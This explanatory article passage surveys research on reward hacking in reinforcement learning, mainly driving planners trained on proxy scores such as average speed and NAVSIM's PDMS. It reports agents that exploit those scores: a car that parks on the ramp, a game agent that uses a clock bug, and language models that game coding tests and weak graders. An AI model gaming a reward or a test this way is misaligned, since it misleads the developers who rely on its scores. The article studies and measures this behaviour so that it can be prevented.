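A small example shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose 20 cars each have 1 kilometre to drive, 19 of them on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 cars average 20 metres per second. If it stays parked on the ramp, the other 19 average 25. The table caps the parked car's travel time at ten minutes.

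| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car parks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 highway cars | 20 m/s, 50 seconds | 25 m/s, 40 seconds |
| Ramp car | 20 m/s, 50 seconds | 0 m/s, 600 seconds |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 23.75 m/s |
| Average commute | 50 seconds | 68 seconds |

Parking one car in 20 directly lowers the average speed by at most a twentieth, because a car's speed can't fall below zero, but it can increase the average commute time without limit. Here, parking the car raises the average speed overall unless at least three other cars are stuck behind it.

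The result also depends on how long the test runs. If it stopped after three minutes, the average commute with the parked car would be 47 seconds, which is better than with merging. The average becomes worse than with merging only after four minutes, so both measures would improve in a short test.

### Wrong weights, wrong measure, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in a proxy, and their traffic simulations include all of them:

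- **Wrong weights:** the proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions. One traffic proxy penalises acceleration too little, and another penalises lane changes too little.
- **Wrong measure:** the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy covers only part of the road network or part of the time. One traffic proxy measures speed only near the merge. A city that monitored only its highways could similarly push congestion into side streets.

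They tested nine proxies in four simulators, mainly by training networks of different sizes. Besides traffic, the tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing *Riverraid*, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | No |
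| Traffic | Too little penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
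| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | Measure | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to worse outcomes, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Testing a reward on a small network first may therefore not reveal the problem. The kind of error does not predict the harm, since giving the wrong weight to acceleration did no damage but giving the wrong weight to lane changes did.

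The count of five depends partly on what the researchers took as the true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only if the patient's real goal is to save money. Later researchers used the same simulator with health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. The count of four harmless proxies is also uncertain. Making the network larger did no harm in *Riverraid* when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, but when Pan and colleagues trained the player for longer with that proxy, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

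A proxy can fail without being obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated trips, using networks from early in training and networks with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, even where the true reward fell. Of the proxies they tested, only average speed at the merge had a negative correlation.

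### What would make a proxy completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what it would take for optimising a proxy never to do harm. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. It is hackable if there are any two policies, A and B, for which

proxy return of B > proxy return of A, but true return of B < true return of A

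In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if their total worth to the owner is no more than that of each room that remains.

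Skalse and colleagues proved that when a robot chooses from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some useful simplified or altered proxy is unhackable. But a neural network's policy can usually vary continuously. For example, it might merge with a probability of 30%, 31% or anything in between. When policies vary this way, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

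The reason is that a policy can mix different ways of driving. Suppose a proxy ignores comfort, so smooth and jerky trips score the same:

| Way of driving | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 10 | 10 |
| Jerky | 10 | 6 |
| Smooth and quicker | 12 | 12 |
| Jerky on 99% of trips, smooth and quicker on 1% | 10.02 | 6.06 |

The mixture in the last row scores slightly higher than smooth driving on the proxy and much lower on the true reward. The same construction works whenever a proxy gives equal scores to two policies that differ in true reward, as long as some other policy scores higher on the proxy. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum.

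This standard is too strict to separate good driving rewards from bad ones, because practically all of them fail it. A training algorithm that maximised the proxy in the table would produce smooth, quicker driving, which is also best on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their result rules out a general guarantee, so they recommend checking the trained policy before using it.

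### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it as a target. Applied to training, it predicts that the true reward will rise with the proxy for a while and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this rise and fall with geometry.

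A policy can be described by how often it meets each situation and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight. This list of frequencies is the policy's *occupancy measure*. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the return. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. Training on a proxy moves the policy's occupancy measure in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face.

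An example with two variables shows the effect. Suppose a planner controls how many cars per minute pass through a junction from the highway (x) and from the ramp (y), and the junction can take nine per minute in total. The designer wants to maximise x + 2y, because the ramp has the longer queue, but the proxy is 2x + y. Training starts with no cars moving and always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest.

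| Stage of training | Highway cars | Ramp cars | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below capacity | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Capacity reached | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Moving along the limit | 8 | 1 | 17 | 10 |
| End | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

While the junction has spare capacity, adding traffic raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once the junction is full, the proxy can rise only if highway cars replace ramp cars, which lowers the true reward. The directions of the two rewards are about 37 degrees apart. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts away from the faces, the true reward always rises at first. Each time training reaches a new face, the true reward may start to fall, and a larger angle makes this more likely.

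Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If θ (theta) is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, training should stop when

proxy gained per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

In the example, the steepest possible gain is 2.24 and sin θ is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.34. Moving along the capacity limit gains only 0.71 per unit of distance, so training stops as soon as the junction is full. This keeps the true reward at 12 instead of letting it fall to 9. The rule doesn't correct the proxy, though, and the best policy would let through nine ramp cars and earn 18. If the proxy had been right, the same rule would have stopped training at 15 points out of a possible 18.

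In experiments on thousands of small artificial problems, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, the true reward rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. Stopping early prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of problem. The rewards were random numbers, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often driving rewards fail. The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the designer assumed, stopping early may not help at all. For a real planner, estimating the occupancy measure would take many simulated drives.

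### Staying close to driving that people already trust

Designers rarely know the angle between their proxy and the true reward, but they often have an existing policy that drives acceptably. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to such a *base policy*. A proxy is reasonable if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the situations the base policy meets and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

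The base policy for the highway merge imitates the standard model of human driving, in which higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so the proxy correlates positively with the goal. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation for the same proxy on trips driven by their own networks. The two results are consistent because the correlation depends on whose driving supplies the data. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so we can learn almost nothing from their driving about how well the proxy scores a car that does.

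This definition counts as acceptable any policy that beats the base policy, even if both are bad. On the other hand, it gives designers a practical threshold, and it leads to a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely does. The guarantee applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

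Suppose r is 0.6, which makes √(1 − r²) equal to 0.8, and consider two changes to the base policy:

| Change in behaviour | Share of time, before and after | χ² | Proxy gain needed to guarantee improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More gentle braking | 20% → 30% | 0.0625 | 0.2 standard deviations |
| Standing still on the ramp | 0.1% → 50% | about 249 | 12.6 standard deviations |

A small gain in average speed is enough to justify braking gently more often. Parking on the ramp would need an enormous gain. Laidlaw and colleagues turn the formula into a training objective:

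maximise proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

Developers of language models usually penalise a policy for choosing different actions from the base policy, but not for changes in how often it reaches each situation. In driving, this penalty can miss large changes in behaviour. Suppose a stopped car has a 10% chance of moving off each second under the base policy and a 1% chance under the new one. The probabilities differ by only 9 percentage points, but the average wait grows from 10 seconds to 100. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment.

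Their traffic results below are medians of five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better. Each penalty is set to the strength that worked best.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on average speed, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
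| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

With the full penalty, training on the flawed proxy achieved 84% of the improvement possible with the true reward. The penalty on actions did nearly as well, despite having no guarantee. All of these networks began training as copies of the base policy, so starting from human-like driving was not enough to prevent the parked car. Laidlaw and colleagues had adjusted the training settings to ensure that hacking occurred without a penalty, so the first row doesn't indicate how often it would happen without that adjustment.

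A designer without access to the true reward couldn't have picked the best penalty strength from these results. Halving that strength made the runs very inconsistent, and quartering it lowered the median to −54.35. Too strong a penalty did much less harm. The strongest one tested, which the formula prescribes when the correlation is close to zero, gave −1.85, still better than the base policy. A cautious designer could have used that penalty without knowing r.

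For a real car, the correlation r may be hard to estimate. If a sample of human driving contains no crashes, a proxy with no collision term could correlate highly with the true objective in that sample, and the guarantee would then rest on a value of r that is far too high. Laidlaw and colleagues also found cases where a better policy exists but the formula can never guarantee any improvement, so the penalty keeps the planner close to the policy it started with.

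Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that is consistent with the assumed correlation. With proxy gain written as p, in the same units as before, their formula is

true gain ≥ rp − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Both formulas start to guarantee an improvement at the same proxy gain, 0.2 in the gentle-braking example. At a gain of 0.25, Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.08 and the newer one 0.15. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than the earlier method in all their test environments. They also note that the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward can fall in situations the base policy never meets.

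### Do more capable planners hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as models grow, unless developers take countermeasures. They also found some support in experiments that changed something other than network size. When they gave the traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More accurate infection data had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task.

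Their own experiments include a counterexample. In *Riverraid*, they rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, though, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

More training has also improved planners with imperfect rewards. Jaeger and colleagues' planner drove much better after a longer training run. Many of the planners that waited at green lights partly or fully stopped doing so with more training, because the waiting came from too little optimisation.

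Studies of language models since 2025 are just as mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8% on coding tasks, while models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45% to 50%. This suggests that a model needs some ability before it can exploit a flawed test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), size made little difference. When models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained against a weak automatic grader, the share of newly credited answers that didn't deserve credit rose by about 25 percentage points for all three.

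Other results favour stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' results on visible tests and on hidden tests of the whole program. Nearly all the agents pass the visible tests, but stronger models do better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores is smaller, though it never disappears. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but the rate was still 11.9% in the largest model with a better reward and clean data.

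Part of the disagreement comes from treating model size, skill and training on the proxy as one thing. A larger model may be better at finding exploits, but it may also be better at doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on identical tasks to try to separate these factors, and it links reinforcement learning after initial training with substantially more hacking.

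Whether a better optimiser is more likely to exploit a proxy depends on whether good behaviour can earn the proxy's highest score. In *SpecBench*, a correct program passes every visible test, so a strong model loses no score by writing one. Similarly, a planner that drives off at a green light can score as high as one that waits. At the highway merge, however, parking gives a higher average speed than any merge that slows the other cars, so a better optimiser is more likely to park.

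Changing the proxy can change the effect of further training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) adds a correction to the average-speed reward, learned from simulated preferences between pairs of drives. Training the traffic policy for longer on the repaired reward maintained or improved its performance. The method also repaired the reward in the insulin task, but longer training on that task eventually made the results worse.

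## Benchmark scores used as training rewards

Pan and colleagues chose average speed as a proxy reward to study what would go wrong. Many planners for real roads now train on the score of a public benchmark, a proxy that was designed for another purpose. The score is a convenient reward because the benchmark comes with thousands of recorded scenes and a program that scores any path without human help. Researchers also use the score to compare their planners, which gives them another reason to train on it.

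### How NAVSIM scores a path

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark with about 103,000 training scenes and 12,000 test scenes from real traffic. The planner receives the sensor data up to one moment and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS), a number from 0 to 1:

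PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) ÷ 12

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
| EP, ego progress | distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if the time to collision ever falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
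| C, comfort | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds a limit, otherwise 1 |

*iPad* (2025), which describes a planner trained on these subscores, gives the time-to-collision threshold as one second.

Suppose a car is coming up behind a slow van. The planned path covers 80% of the safe distance, stays on the road, hits nothing and brakes gently, but at one point the van is only 0.8 seconds away. The path scores

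1 × 1 × (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 + 2 × 1) ÷ 12 = 0.50

If the car brakes earlier, it might cover only 70% of the safe distance but stay more than a second from the van. Its score is then (3.5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12 = 0.875, so braking earlier scores much higher.

PDMS scores an idle car above one that crashes, which most of the older driving rewards failed to do. A car that stays put when it could have moved scores 7/12, or 0.58, if it passes the other checks, while a car that hits another vehicle scores 0. But PDMS still tolerates a high risk of crashing. If a successful drive scores 1, setting off has a higher expected score than staying put as long as the chance of a crash is below 42%.

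The PDMS formula comes from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses it at run time to choose among candidate paths each time it replans. A planner trained on PDMS in NAVSIM instead gets one score for a whole four-second path and never has to replan from where that path leads.

The benchmark's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS, which also multiplies by terms for driving direction and traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and two stricter comfort checks to the average. EPDMS waives a penalty when the recorded human driver broke the same rule. In the full test, the planner plans a second time from synthetic images, and Yang and colleagues note that these images depend on what it did first.

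### Learning from a group of paths

The usual way to train on such a score is the method introduced earlier, which compares several sampled paths for the same scene. Its name, *group-relative*, refers to the *advantage* that the training algorithm computes for each path:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The further a path's advantage is from zero, the more the algorithm raises or lowers its likelihood. Here are four possible paths for the car behind the van:

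| Path | PDMS | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lane safely, 80% progress | 0.917 | +0.93 |
| Brakes early, 70% progress | 0.875 | +0.82 |
| Brakes late, 80% progress | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Leaves the road | 0 | −1.56 |

The group average replaces a separate network that estimates the expected reward, which makes the method simple to run. It also makes a path's advantage depend on the other paths in the group. Without the path that leaves the road, the late-braking path's advantage would be −1.41 instead of −0.20.

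Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. Two paths that score 0.900 and 0.901 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one had crashed and the other had driven perfectly. *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) omits the division. Its planner scored 86.7 on a 100-point version of PDMS after imitation learning. Group-relative training raised this to 88.4 with two paths per group and to 89.6 with eight. Using ten brought no further gain.

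A planner trained by imitation tends to produce paths too similar to compare usefully, because each training scene shows only what one driver did. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore have their planner sample two paths for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down.

### What a high score predicts

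PDMS is a much better guide to driving performance than the measure it replaced, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between PDMS and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90. In a set of seven planners, distance from the human path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop score.

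The PDMS and closed-loop rankings did not match perfectly. A planner called SafeDrive had the best collision, road and time-to-collision subscores of the eight planners and came third on PDMS, but only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of the test used for these figures reports slow driving separately. Among the subscores, progress was the best predictor of closed-loop performance (0.83) and avoiding collisions was the worst (0.45). All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so that subscore hardly distinguished them.

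A correlation across planners doesn't show what happens when one planner trains on the score. As with average speed at the highway merge, the correlation describes the driving in the data, and training can produce a different kind of driving.

### Wrong-way driving at almost no cost

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines what PDMS leaves out and whether planners trained on it get worse in those respects. The researchers work at the University of North Texas and a Toyota laboratory, and most of the planners they tested came from other groups.

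In one test of NAVSIM's PDMS score, paths that follow the route were shifted sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres at the same speed. In 42 cases, from 37 scenes, the shifted path ran against the direction of traffic but passed every check that the original passed, with almost the same progress. These paths covered 8.8 metres the wrong way on average, and the average score changed by 0.00002. NAVSIM computes a subscore for driving direction but gives it a weight of zero in PDMS. A wrong-way path therefore loses points only if it also fails another check, for instance because a recorded vehicle is in the way.

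Zhu and colleagues rescored the same pairs with direction included in the weighted average, at the same weight as progress, and the wrong-way paths lost 0.278. When they instead multiplied the score by the direction term, as EPDMS does, those paths lost 0.797.

Searching for high-scoring paths can expose this gap without any further training. The TOAD method starts from a trained planner's proposals and repeatedly generates new paths around those with the highest predicted PDMS. On a set of difficult scenes, one round of search raised the top candidate's PDMS by 0.008, while its direction subscore fell from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD also has penalties that limit the search, and its final path kept to the correct direction more often than the top candidate did. When the search targeted EPDMS instead, which includes direction, direction compliance rose slightly.

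### Pass marks and smoothed paths

PDMS scores comfort only as pass or fail. The limit for braking is 4.05 metres per second squared, so braking at 4 scores the same as braking at 1. Zhu and colleagues checked 291,504 combinations of planner and scene, and only 410 failed the comfort test. Because nearly every path passes, the comfort term gives a planner almost no incentive to drive more smoothly.

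PDMS also leaves many ties. The planner DiffusionDriveV2 considers 800 candidate paths for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates shared the top PDMS, about 147 on average. Some of these paths were smooth and others zigzagged. Their *heading jitter*, which adds up how abruptly the planned direction changes from one half-second to the next, ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians.

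A graded comfort term would not have been enough to fix this. Zhu and colleagues tried three, and DiffusionDriveV2 kept most of its lead over its less jittery predecessor with each. This is because NAVSIM measures comfort after the simulated controller has followed the path, and the controller smooths out much of the zigzag. When they averaged neighbouring points of DiffusionDriveV2's paths, they removed at least 70% of the jitter, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

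The same smoothing appears in ReCogDrive-2B, a planner built around a vision-language model. Reinforcement learning on PDMS raised the average peak acceleration in its plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the peak in the simulated car's motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20.

### One planner that got worse and one that improved

Zhu and colleagues compared released planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive-2B and NoRD both used PDMS as the reward, but their results were very different. Higher is better in every row except jitter.

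| | ReCogDrive-2B, before | ReCogDrive-2B, after | NoRD, before | NoRD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| EPDMS | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Driving direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

ReCogDrive-2B's higher score partly reflects better driving. For example, it stayed on the road in 90.7% of the difficult scenes after training, up from 82.7%. But it kept to its lane less reliably and its jitter more than tripled, neither of which affects PDMS.

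NoRD improved on every row. It started from a much lower score, so it could gain a lot by avoiding crashes and staying on the road. It also chooses its paths from a fixed set taken from human driving, which may prevent zigzags. Zhu and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation, but nobody has tested it by training NoRD without the fixed set.

NoRD's progress subscore rose by 0.091, a real improvement that is easy to misread because its plans became slightly slower and shorter. PDMS counts progress as zero when a path crashes or leaves the road. The subscore rose because the share of paths that avoided both increased from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress among those paths hardly changed.

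Dang and colleagues report a more serious conflict between the two scores. They found that training on PDMS significantly lowers the EPDMS of diffusion planners, which generate paths by refining random noise. They include ReCogDrive among these planners, but Zhu and colleagues measured a small rise in its EPDMS. The EPDMS check that compares consecutive plans for comfort may account for some of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues ran the full two-stage test, ReCogDrive-2B's score on this check fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the first stage, but its overall EPDMS did not change significantly. Versions of the scoring program also differ, and Dang and colleagues mention a bug in an earlier one that made scores too low.

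Their own planner, which outputs its path as a sequence of tokens, improved on both scores after training on PDMS. They conclude that token-based planners are less prone to reward hacking. They may be right, but the planners they compare differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

### Gains that depend on the controller

A possible defence of PDMS is that a jagged plan does no harm if the controller turns it into a smooth ride, since passengers feel only the car's motion. Zhu and colleagues tested how far this defence holds by changing the controller.

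They ran the planners in closed loop for four seconds, with a new plan every half-second, in 288 scenes selected because an earlier planner had failed in them. In one condition, a tracking controller followed each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly where the plan said it should be half a second later, at the planned speed. These are the average PDMS results:

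| Planner | Tracking, before | Tracking, after | Playback, before | Playback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |

Reinforcement learning improved all three planners with the tracking controller. With playback, it improved NoRD but made ReCogDrive-2B and Qwen-Drive much worse. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with tracking but rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

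The damage came mainly from replanning. When Zhu and colleagues made the trained Qwen-Drive keep its first plan for the whole four seconds, switching to playback changed its average score by only 0.005. In an earlier run with playback, 83% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan set the speed for that moment about 2.2 metres per second higher on average than the previous plan had, so the slowdown kept being postponed. In one scene the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second and left the road, whereas the planner from before reinforcement learning kept it on the road.

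Real cars don't follow a planned trajectory exactly, as playback assumes, and Zhu and colleagues say that a benchmark isn't flawed because its controller makes a planner work well. But a real car won't use NAVSIM's controller either, so a developer who trains with one controller and deploys with another has to measure the improvement again. The experiment covered only short, difficult scenes in which other traffic did not react, so it doesn't show how often such reversals would occur on the road.

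### A speed error that repeats

*Beyond the Benchmark*, which cites the study by Zhu and colleagues, reports a similar failure in adapting a released planner to a new vehicle. The researchers recorded 51 minutes (13.2 kilometres) of ordinary downtown driving. They trained the planner to imitate the driver, then applied reinforcement learning with an extended version of EPDMS that adds rules for stop signs, pedestrian crossings and people directing traffic. The closed-loop test used 90 four-second events in generated video. Half were chosen because the released planner had failed on them in open loop.

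| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions | Speed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% | +0.18 m/s |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% | +0.64 m/s |
| Imitation, then reward for planned paths | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% | +0.70 m/s |
| Imitation, then reward for executed motion | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% | −0.07 m/s |

Rewarding planned paths produced the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop driving. The last column shows how much faster than its current speed the car plans to go in the first part of its path when researchers change the speed input and keep the camera images fixed. An offset of 0.70 metres per second is small within a four-second plan, but the car repeats it each time it replans, about every half-second. If nothing in the scene corrected the error, seven replans would add about 4.9 metres per second, or 18 km/h.

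This error barely changes the reward. When the researchers made the first part of recorded human paths 1 metre per second faster and left the rest unchanged, the average score changed by less than 0.001. Most of the gain in the open-loop score came from higher comfort scores, while progress scores fell slightly.

The offset doesn't fully explain the drop in success, because imitation had already produced most of the offset and reinforcement learning on planned paths added only 0.06. The evidence that this reward failed to correct an existing error is stronger than the evidence that it created one. The test is also small. The fall from 84.4% to 78.1% amounts to about six events out of 90, averaged over three training runs.

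The remedy was to feed the car's own motion back to the planner during training and score what the car does over several replans. Reusing the recorded camera images, instead of generating new ones with a model, cuts the computing time per trial from 17 seconds to 0.9 seconds. Scoring the executed motion this way raised success to 94.4%.

A further term brought it to 95.2% and restored the open-loop score to its level after imitation:

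reward = score of executed motion × (0.5 + 0.5h)

Here h is 1 if the speed change at the start of the plan is within 1 metre per second of the range seen in human driving under similar conditions. It falls to 0 as the gap grows to 2 metres per second, and it is also 0 if the car hits something or leaves the road. A plan that lurches forward can therefore lose half its reward even if the rest of the drive goes well.

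The harm from rewarding planned paths did not recur when the researchers repeated the training stages on NAVSIM. Success in 180 closed-loop events was 88.3% after imitation, 89.6% after adding the reward for planned paths and 90.9% with the reward for executed motion. The reward was EPDMS without the three extra traffic rules, so it was similar but not identical to the first one. The NAVSIM runs also used far more varied training recordings. Either difference could have affected the result, and the paper does not separate their effects.

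### Evidence from other groups

*Beyond the Benchmark* and the study by Zhu and colleagues share four authors, so they do not independently confirm each other. Other groups have found parts of the same pattern.

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) trained a planner to generate paths that match a requested score. In an early version, requesting a higher score made the paths more aggressive and the overall results worse. The researchers explain that the highest-scoring paths often lie just inside a limit. In the van example, the ideal path gets as far as it can while staying barely more than a second from a collision, so a small error puts it below that threshold. Results improved when the researchers gave the planner the time to collision at every moment of the path instead of a single pass or fail. The method used no reinforcement learning, which suggests that the shape of the score is part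 of the problem.

*Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) used a predicted open-loop score to choose among eight paths from Alpamayo 1.5, one of NVIDIA's driving models. In closed-loop simulation, the car made more progress and left the road less often, but collided slightly more. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a planner that uses cameras with planners that don't. The gap between them was much wider in closed loop than in open loop, even over the same short period. In open loop, each planner receives the car's true recorded motion, which contains a good deal of information about what the driver will do next.

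Two other studies from 2026 concern post-training. According to Zhu and colleagues, *World Engine* shows that open-loop gains do not always carry over to closed-loop driving. *Beyond the Benchmark* cites *NavSafe-∞* for the finding that open-loop reinforcement learning can trade safety margin for progress. Together, the work from other groups makes it likely that the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results is real. The evidence for complete reversals, in which training on the score makes closed-loop driving worse than before, comes mostly from the two studies with shared authors.

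### Scores from human raters

Some benchmarks score planners using human ratings instead of rules. In Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving, people rated up to three possible paths for each scene. The rater feedback score compares a planner's path with the rated ones and gives it the rating of the closest match, reduced if the match is poor. The path the human driver took averages 8.13, so a planner can outscore the driver by choosing a path that raters prefer.

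Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, identified two ways for a planner to exploit this score as a reward. The score is based on the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a path could swerve towards the kerb at two seconds and return by three. It is also based only on the best match with a rated path, so a planner could learn to aim for whichever well-rated path is easiest to copy.

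For training, they therefore check the position at every second from one to five and replace the best match with a weighted sum:

score at one moment = Σ weight × rating × closeness

Each weight is proportional to e^(τ × rating), where τ (tau) sets how strongly the sum favours highly rated paths. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving closer to one path.

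Suppose raters gave one path a 9 and another a 6. With τ at 0.3, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29. If the planner matches one path exactly, its closeness to that path is 1. Suppose its closeness to the other path is 0.1.

| The planner copies | Best match | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| The path rated 9 | 9 | 6.6 |
| The path rated 6 | 6 | 2.4 |

Copying the worse path earns two-thirds as much reward as copying the better one under the original score, but just over a third as much under the new score.

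Lu and colleagues trained on 338 driving sequences and tested on 100 others with Waymo's original score. Their planner started at 7.70, and training on the original score raised it to 7.99. Checking more moments made no real difference (7.97), the weighted sum helped (8.15), and combining both changes with τ at 0.3 gave 8.21. All these figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its test result.

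The test can't show whether the extra checks prevent swerving, because it too measures only at three and five seconds. Lu and colleagues also don't report finding a planner that used either exploit. In one variant, which sampled paths for a single predicted intention, the score kept rising on the training sequences while it fell on the test sequences. They call this the signature of reward hacking, but ordinary overfitting to 338 sequences would produce the same pattern.

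### What companies disclose

Papers affiliated with Toyota, Xiaomi and Li Auto describe rewards in detail, and some list every weight. These rewards are for research planners, so they don't show how the software in cars on sale was trained.

NVIDIA's guide for Alpamayo advises developers on adapting the models, so it doesn't document the reward used for any particular car. It suggests four reward terms but doesn't specify how to measure progress. The collision penalty of 10 equals the reward for 10 metres of driving if progress is measured in metres, but the reward for ten whole trips if progress is the fraction of the route completed.

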